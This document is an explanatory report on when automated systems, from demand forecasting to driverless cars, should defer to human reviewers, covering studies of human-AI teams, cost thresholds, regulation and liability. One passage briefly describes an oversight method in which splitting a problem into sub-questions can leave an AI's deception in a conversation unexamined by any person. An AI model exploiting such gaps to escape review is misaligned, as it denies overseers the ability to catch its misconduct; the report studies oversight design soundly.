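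The size and direction of a planner's change to a forecast help predict whether it will improve accuracy. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) collected more than 60,000 demand forecasts from four companies for *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*. In three of the companies, planners' adjustments improved accuracy on average. Large adjustments helped more, while small ones often did harm, perhaps because planners need a definite reason to make a large change but can make a small one on a hunch. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones and more often went in the wrong direction, which suggests planners were too optimistic about sales. A company could therefore reasonably ask for a reason before accepting an upward adjustment.

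Some overrides have little to do with judgement. At Alibaba's warehouses, software tells workers which box to use and how to pack it. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* that workers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages, which slowed packing. Sometimes they knew of a better solution, and sometimes they could not or would not follow a complicated instruction exactly. The researchers built software that predicted when workers would switch to a larger box and changed the instructions beforehand.

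They then randomly assigned orders to the old software or the new. Among the packages that the new software targeted, the share that workers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%. Better instructions prevented some overrides without anyone deciding whether the worker or the software was right.

Alibaba has also given algorithms the final say over stock orders. *AI vs. human buyers* (2023) reports that they ran out of goods less often than human buyers and held less stock, though the algorithms' developers made the comparison. According to Chicago Booth's *Robotic and human buyers*, the algorithms took over all the slow-moving products so buyers could concentrate on the best sellers. Deferring by product type in this way requires no estimate of p for each order.

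People also differ greatly in how well they override. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's study of bail decisions, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of their overrides were no better than random choices. If planners vary as much, the team's average h is a poor guide, and the company should send doubtful cases to the planners who have handled such cases well.

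Experience seems to help. Infobae's *La IA es más efectiva cuando complementa la experiencia humana* (2026) describes an experiment with almost 6,000 people who pick groceries for customers of the delivery company Instacart. Those who received AI directions to products worked 3.29% faster, and their refund rate fell by 3.83%. Less experienced workers relied more on the AI without consistently doing better, while experienced ones combined its suggestions with their own judgement, especially on complex orders and at busy times. One of the researchers works for Instacart's parent company.

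### Experiments that combine people and AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g). The table compares people working with AI to whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

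| Experiments | Combination compared with the better of the two alone (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| People better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI better than the people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Choosing between set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating text, images or other content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

Two tasks from one of these experiments show the pattern. In sorting pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and the AI alone 73%, and together they reached 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and the AI alone 73%, but together they reached only 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI.

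This evidence against deferral is weaker than it may seem, because in more than 95% of the systems a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice, whereas a system with a threshold decides most cases alone. Only three experiments divided the task between people and AI in advance. Their average g was +0.22, but with so few results the true effect could easily be negative. An AI that is better than people overall may also be worse than them on the cases it defers.

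The average loss also depends on which years are included. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect among studies from 2022 and 2023. Results varied widely between experiments too, so the average is a poor prediction for any one depot.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found much the same result in a larger analysis of newer AI. They pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them new. People with AI again did better than people alone (g of 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (g of −0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 results, because most studies never tested the AI alone. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but other features of those experiments could explain this correlation.

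The same three researchers ran both analyses, so the second is not an independent replication. AI agents did the searching and data extraction for the second analysis, with only small checks by the researchers.

### Accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice

People can accept the software's suggestion without checking it, which is called overreliance. This raises m, the share of errors they miss. They can also reject good advice, often after seeing the software make one mistake. This algorithm aversion raises s, the share of correct decisions they spoil.

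People can rely too much on an AI without their average accuracy changing much. When Shi and colleagues showed people three possible answers from Sonnet with reasons for each, overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%. But accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on the questions that Sonnet got wrong by itself, and rose by 7.3 percentage points on those it got right. They caution that comparing these groups of questions does not prove that the suggestions caused the difference.

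Aversion is most likely when people see the software's mistakes but not its overall record. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues showed in 2015 that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less willing to rely on it, even when it had outperformed them. If software gets 2% of slots wrong, a planner who sees 100 of its suggestions has an 87% chance of seeing at least one mistake, so nearly every planner will soon have a reason to distrust the software.

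Experts also underuse good advice. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a randomized study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. By one measure, the AI was better than 78% of them, but its advice did not improve their average accuracy because they gave it too little weight.

Incentives can push people to rely on an algorithm too much or too little. INFORMS's *Why Supply Chains Still Need Humans in the AI Era* notes that some employees follow an algorithm because disagreeing with it feels professionally risky. Managers at Amazon's warehouses had a reason to override theirs, because they feared that having too few workers would hurt their area's productivity. According to BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem*, they repeatedly overrode software that set staffing levels, complaining that it missed urgent needs and differences between workers.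 Amazon plans to limit these overrides. Without a comparison of results with and without them, it is unclear whether the limits will mostly block overrides based on unjustified distrust or on useful local knowledge.

### How the request affects the answer

Including a suggested answer in a request encourages the person to agree with it. Xu and colleagues found that people shown two AI answers tended to fix on the first and discount the second, even when the second was right. On tedious tasks, people used the suggestion as a shortcut instead of checking it.

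The AI's questions to a person can also leave out the one that matters. In one of their methods, the AI split each problem into smaller questions and passed the doubtful ones to a person. When the problem was to judge whether an AI was being deceptive in a conversation about gardening, for example, the smaller questions could be about the gardening advice, so nobody was asked about the deception. Similarly, if a car asks a person only which lane is open, the answer may not mention that a police officer is waving the car back.

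Shorter reviews cost less but can raise h. Suppose a depot halves review time, which cuts the cost of each review from $2 to $1, but the planner's error rate rises from 2% to 6%. If a missed slot loses $40, the full cost of asking rises from $2.80 to $3.40. Time pressure can lead people to accept whatever the software proposes or, like the drivers in the earlier simulator experiments, to choose the cautious action regardless of its advice.

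People also miss more errors when errors are rare. In a simulated baggage search by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in 2005, participants missed 7% of targets when half the bags contained one, but 30% when only one bag in a hundred did. A person who has approved thousands of sound plans has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong. When the software raises alarms instead of suggesting answers, the rarity of real problems leads people to trust it too little. After 49 false alarms, a planner may dismiss the 50th even though it is real.

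A lower threshold sends more cases to people, but a smaller share of those cases contain errors, so people may catch a smaller share of the errors they see.

### Ways to reduce h

**A second opinion** works best when the two people make different mistakes. If each is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong 1% of the time. If half of each person's errors come from a shared cause, such as a blurred camera, both are wrong about 5% of the time. In Xu and colleagues' tests, individuals scored 43.5% and votes among several people scored 49.9%, a useful but modest gain. A person may also give a better second opinion on an AI's answer than another AI would. Shi and colleagues found that Sonnet's errors overlapped more with Google's Gemini's than with people's.

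Asking the person a neutral question, with no suggested answer, keeps their judgement independent. Whether this lowers h depends on p. In Shi and colleagues' figures, showing Sonnet's suggestions raised m by 16.1 percentage points and lowered s by 7.3 points. If those changes were the same for every kind of case, suggestions would raise h whenever p was above about 31%, which favours hiding them in the most doubtful cases.

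Other results suggest that seeing the AI's answer can help people. On the questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident, its suggestions raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, mostly because people adopted correct suggestions. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a meta-analysis of 52 health-care studies in which clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when the AI or the clinician handed over to the other. A company can try to get both an independent judgment and the benefit of the AI's advice by asking for the person's answer before showing the AI's. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomized trial with clinicians, AI advice improved diagnosis whether it came before or after the clinicians' own opinion, with no significant difference between the two. A neutral question doesn't prevent every mistake either,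 as the wrong answer about the Austin school bus showed.

Showing the AI's confidence can help people decide when to trust it, but only if the AI tends to be more confident when it is right. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared AIs that were each right 66% of the time. People working with them were more likely to do better than either they or the AI did alone when the AI's confidence clearly separated right answers from wrong ones. This may partly explain why Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) found no significant average benefit from displaying confidence.

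**Planted test cases** have known answers, so a company can use them to measure m directly. Airport security staff already see fake weapons that software inserts into X-ray images. If an agent misses 10 of 200 planted errors, the agent's true miss rate is probably between 2% and 9%. Planted cases also make errors more common, which should keep people more alert. However, they take up staff time, and a vehicle must never act on the answer to a planted case. They are also useful only if staff can't tell them from real requests.

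Practice on rare events between real ones can reduce misses. In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of searching with frequent targets and immediate feedback helped people find rare targets afterwards. Practice is less useful for events nobody thought to include, and these are often the ones that confuse the software.

The field studies most strongly support handing over cases where the person has **information that the AI lacks**. Walton College's *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* gives the examples of a supplier's strike, unusual weather and a competitor's supply problems. Software can prompt the planner to report any such event and then recalculate the order itself, much as the spare-parts chain did with its merchants' forecasts. A remote assistant who sees only the car's camera feeds has less to add than one who can also phone the police about a closed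 road and may learn something the cameras could not show.

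## Who decides how much risk a system may take before it defers?

At present, the company that runs the system mostly decides. It pays for remote staff, refunds and delays, while cyclists, bus passengers and people waiting for an ambulance bear much of the harm when its vehicles make mistakes or block the road. The cheapest threshold for the company may therefore be bad for the public.

### How costs to others change the choice

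Suppose a driverless car at a dark junction has a 1 in 8,000 chance of making the wrong decision. A wrong decision causes a loss of $2 million, of which the company expects to pay $200,000. A remote assistant is wrong 1 time in 10,000, and each call costs the company $10 in staff time and delay. Stopping costs the company $40 in refunds. The car also delays other traffic, which costs other people $5 if it waits for an answer and $20 if it stops on a quiet street. Stopping on a busy street, where the car might block an ambulance, costs them $300.

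| Choice | Expected cost to the company | Expected cost to others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive on | $25 | $225 | $250 |
| Ask | $30 | $185 | $215 |
| Stop on a quiet street | $40 | $20 | $60 |
| Stop on a busy street | $40 | $300 | $340 |

The company does best if the car drives on, whether the street is quiet or busy. But when everyone's losses count, the car should stop on the quiet street and request human help on the busy one.

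A company may also have far more to fear from a serious crash than the damages it would pay. Cruise never regained its driverless permit after its car dragged a pedestrian in 2023, and General Motors stopped funding the service, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Companies have much less reason to worry about holding up a bus, because each passenger loses too little to sue. The conflict of interest is therefore probably greatest for small harms spread over many people. Charging a company for every minute its stopped car blocks a lane would make it pay for some of that harm. *Regulating Robotaxis* (2026), a law review article, proposes regulating congestion and other burdens that robotaxis place on the public.

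### What the law requires

None of the rules in this table sets a probability of error above which a system must defer.

| Rules | Status in early December 2026 | Safety standard | Safety case required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Human oversight in proportion to the risk | No |
| UN regulation on automated driving | Due to take effect in January 2027 | A competent and careful human driver | Yes |
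| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Passed, but the safety principles are still in draft | A careful and competent human driver | Yes, through the UN regulation |
| US federal rules | Bills pending in Congress | General vehicle safety law | No, self-assessment is voluntary |
| California's 2026 rules | Adopted in April, with some parts phased in | No "unreasonable risk" | Yes |

The EU AI Act's rules on human oversight, set out in the European Commission's *Article 14*, cover AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The people overseeing such a system must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions. Oversight must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". Like the threshold formula, this requires more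 caution when mistakes would do more damage, but the company still has to choose the threshold.

Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), they now start on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act itself, including some software for managing workers, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

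Even then, Article 14 will not apply directly to driverless cars, because the EU approves road vehicles under separate laws. The Act only obliges the European Commission to take its requirements into account when writing new rules under those laws. The amendments treat machinery similarly, so AI safety systems in warehouse robots will come under machinery law. The Commission must add matching requirements to that law, and these must apply by August 2028.

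Most delivery scheduling will probably fall outside the high-risk rules. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), AI used solely for purposes such as efficiency or convenience is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger people. A warehouse robot's system for detecting people would count as a safety component, while software that only picks the emptiest shelf would not.

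In June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum adopted two texts on automated driving. One is a regulation for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals. It takes effect after six months unless more than a fifth of them object, according to the notice the United Nations (2026) sent them on 30 July. The other is for a different but overlapping group that includes the US. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that each country must put it into effect through its own rules.

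Under new global rules, manufacturers must show that their system drives at least as safely as a competent and careful human. They also need an audited safety management system and must keep monitoring their vehicles on the road, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). A session report on GlobalAutoRegs describes the rules as relying more on these processes and the safety case than on strict pass-fail tests. UN Regulation 157, by contrast, fixes details such as the 10-second wait for a driver to take over.

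The new regulation is vague about remote help. *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems* (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026), a proposal for the regulation's next version, counts 19 references to "remote" but only one defined term, remote termination. Without agreed definitions, two countries could set quite different requirements for the same remote assistance centre.

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles for deciding whether a vehicle may drive itself. These principles must aim for vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The draft in the government's *Automated vehicles* (2026) treats this as a higher standard than the average driver, because the average includes drunk and distracted drivers.

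The government considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have, but left it out of the draft. Early fleets will be too small to prove that they meet one, a fair benchmark is hard to choose, and collision figures arrive only after the decision to authorise a vehicle. The draft sets out ten principles for how vehicles should behave. The ninth comes closest to a rule for deferral. Under it, a vehicle should recognise its limits, including those of its driving software, and respond suitably when it may exceed them. Under the sixth, vehicles should avoid disproportionately increasing risk to any group of road users.

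The consultation closed on 9 September, and the final statement is due before Parliament in 2027, according to the insurance brokers' association BIBA (2026). The statement will not cover handing control back to a person in the driver's seat, which the government plans to deal with in other rules.

In the US, the federal road safety agency, NHTSA, encourages companies to publish safety self-assessments but does not approve or comment on them, as the law firm Covington explains in *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). Companies also decide for themselves how much communication delay is safe between a vehicle and its remote staff, according to Senator Markey's office (2026). In March, Markey announced plans for a bill that would set standards for this delay and for staff qualifications, and require companies to report on their remote operations.

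A House committee has advanced another bill that would override much state regulation of automated driving, according to Vital City. If Congress passed it before any federal standard for remote staff existed, it could remove state protections without replacing them.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles now requires a safety case covering at least 14 areas before it issues a permit. Before it allows commercial service, it must be satisfied that the system poses no "unreasonable risk" of death or injury, but the rules do not define that term. The company therefore proposes a level of risk, and the department judges it without a published threshold.

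The rules do set numbers for what is easier to check. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), cars must complete 50,000 test miles at each stage and heavy trucks 500,000. Companies must answer first responders within 30 seconds and direct their vehicles to leave an emergency zone within two minutes of an official order.

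Remote assistants need training and a valid driving licence, which may be foreign. They must be able to immobilise a vehicle and bring it to a controlled stop. Remote drivers must also have held a licence for three years, and those who drive heavy trucks must observe the same limits on working hours as drivers in the cab.

Before these rules, the department could only suspend or revoke a permit. It can now cut the size of a fleet, restrict its hours, roads or weather conditions, or require a person on board. In November, it banned Waymo from the state's freeways, while the company's service on surface streets continued (Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026)). Targeted restrictions are useful because a company's estimates of p may be good on city streets and poor on freeways.

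### Numerical limits

The best argument for a fixed numerical limit is that outsiders can check whether a company has met it, and the company can't explain away a breach. If emergency calls must be answered within 30 seconds, a call that waits 53 minutes breaks the limit.

Limits on rare harms, such as road deaths, are much harder to check, because a new fleet can easily go its first year without a death even if it is more dangerous than human drivers.

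A legal limit on p itself would have a worse flaw. If the law required a car to defer to a human whenever its estimated chance of error was above 1 in 10,000, a company could comply more cheaply with software that underestimated that chance. The regulator would also have to test calibration, which takes tens of thousands of cases for probabilities this small.

### Safety cases

A safety case lets a regulator examine the reasoning behind a threshold before anyone gets hurt. The company can set out its estimates of p, L, c and h, the evidence for each, and what the vehicle does if nobody responds to a handover request. A safety case can also cover events too rare to count, and it lets the company use different thresholds for a school bus and an empty van.

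The main weakness is that the company writes the argument and knows far more than the reviewer. Before December 2025, Waymo could have truthfully written that its confirmation requests had worked in smaller power cuts. A reviewer would have needed to ask what happens when 800 cars need confirmation at once. California's department may bring in outside experts, which should help, but a vague standard such as "unreasonable risk" still makes a well-written case hard to reject.

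### Liability after harm

Making companies pay for all the harm they cause has a great advantage over the other approaches because the regulator doesn't need to know p or h. In the earlier junction example, the company's costs would equal the totals in the last column, so it would have a financial reason to stop on the quiet street and ask on the busy one. Changing Lanes' *‘As Good as Ridehail’ Isn’t Good Enough (But It's Close)* supports a principle of this kind, "Operators Always Pay", from the transport regulators' association IATR.

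Companies won't pay for all the harm they cause. A patient whose ambulance arrives late may not be able to prove that the delay made the illness worse, and few bus passengers will sue over lost time. Fines can also be too small to matter. Koopman told ABC7 News (*Driverless cars can now get citations*) that a ticket for several hundred dollars means little to a big company, though a public record of violations may influence it. California's new police notices for driverless cars carry no specified penalty.

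A company may also be unable to pay full damages. If it can pay at most $5 million for a death valued at $14.2 million, it has a financial reason to set L almost three times too low. California requires companies to show that they can pay damages, through insurance or otherwise. This reduces the problem if the required amount is high enough.

Liability claims may also take years to settle, while a fleet can repeat the same mistake the next morning. Liability therefore works best alongside a safety case, with fixed limits for things a regulator can measure quickly, such as response times.

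### What outsiders would need to know

All seven companies that Senator Markey questioned refused to say how often their remote staff intervene. The intervention rate alone would not be enough to judge whether a threshold is sensible, but five statistics together would help a lot.

| Figure | What it would help outsiders judge |
|---|---|
| Requests per 1,000 miles, and the share that staff answer | How much the fleet relies on people |
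| Response times, including the slowest 1% | Whether there are enough staff when demand is high |
| Wrong answers in a checked sample | The staff's error rate, h |
| Unanswered requests, and what each vehicle did next | Whether vehicles stop safely and out of the way |
| Errors made without asking, with the software's stated p | Whether the threshold is too high or the software is overconfident |

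Average response times can hide the slow days that matter. If staff answer in 5 seconds on 364 days of the year and in 10 minutes on the remaining day, with the same number of requests each day, the yearly average is still under 7 seconds.

The last figure is the most useful for judging the threshold. If most of the errors had a stated p just below the threshold, lowering it would have sent them to a person. If the software was almost certain it was right, lowering the threshold would have caught few of them, and the company needs to fix the software instead.

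The companies have a reasonable case for keeping some of this private. Competitors could use request rates to work out a company's staffing costs and which situations its software has trouble handling. Publishing the rates could also reward companies for asking less often, even when asking is safer. California's old disengagement reports created a similar incentive by counting how often test vehicles had to leave automated mode, and the state has dropped them.

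These arguments are weaker for wrong answers, unanswered requests and slow responses, which reveal little about how the software works and directly affect people on the street. A regulator could publish figures on these and keep the request rates and stated probabilities confidential. California's department plans to protect company secrets through contracts with the outside experts who review safety cases, and it could protect the confidential figures the same way.

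The state's new reports cover only part of what outsiders would need. Companies must report each "immobilisation", including how long the vehicle was stopped, whether it blocked an emergency crew and whether several of the company's vehicles were stuck at once. But a stop counts only if someone has to retrieve the vehicle or drive it, in person or remotely. In the San Francisco power cut, Waymo's cars drove on by themselves after more than 1,500 of their 1,593 long stops. The company would not have to report those stops as immobilisations, even if a car had blocked a junction for half an hour while it waited for advice.

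### When a person approves a bad decision

After the Uber crash in Tempe, prosecutors decided they had no basis for charging the company with a crime. The operator, who had been watching a phone, later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. The operator deserved some of the blame, but Uber's staffing and software choices had made the crash more likely. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over.

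Blaming a person is harder to justify when they were paying attention. Suppose a company gives each remote agent 15 seconds per request, and tests show that trained agents get 6% of answers wrong with 15 seconds but only 2% with 30. Over 10,000 requests, the shorter limit leads to about 400 extra wrong answers. Disciplining the agents would not address the cause, because the company chose the time limit and could have predicted the result. A fair test of responsibility is whether a competent person could have been expected to decide correctly with the same time and information.

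Letting a company escape liability whenever a person approves a decision would also distort the threshold. Suppose a car has a 1 in 50,000 chance of being wrong, a human assistant has a 1 in 10,000 chance, a mistake costs $2 million and a call to the assistant costs $1. If the company pays only for mistakes the software makes alone, its expected cost is $40 when the car acts and $1 when the car asks. The company would then have a reason to make the car ask, even though asking raises the total expected cost from $40 to $201 and makes a mistake five times more likely.

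American and British courts generally hold employers responsible for mistakes that their employees make at work, which limits this problem for remote agents and depot planners. The problem remains for car owners because they are not the manufacturer's employees.

Warning people about automation bias doesn't solve it. A planner who has to approve 200 routes an hour may know about the bias and still have no time to check them. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act focuses on the companies that supply AI systems and doesn't adequately address design and working conditions as causes of the bias. They also see difficulties in enforcing a duty to make people aware of it.

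The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 generally protects the person in the driver's seat from prosecution for how a car drives itself. That protection can end if the car signals them to take over and they don't do so before the warning period ends, so the length of the warning also affects who is legally responsible.
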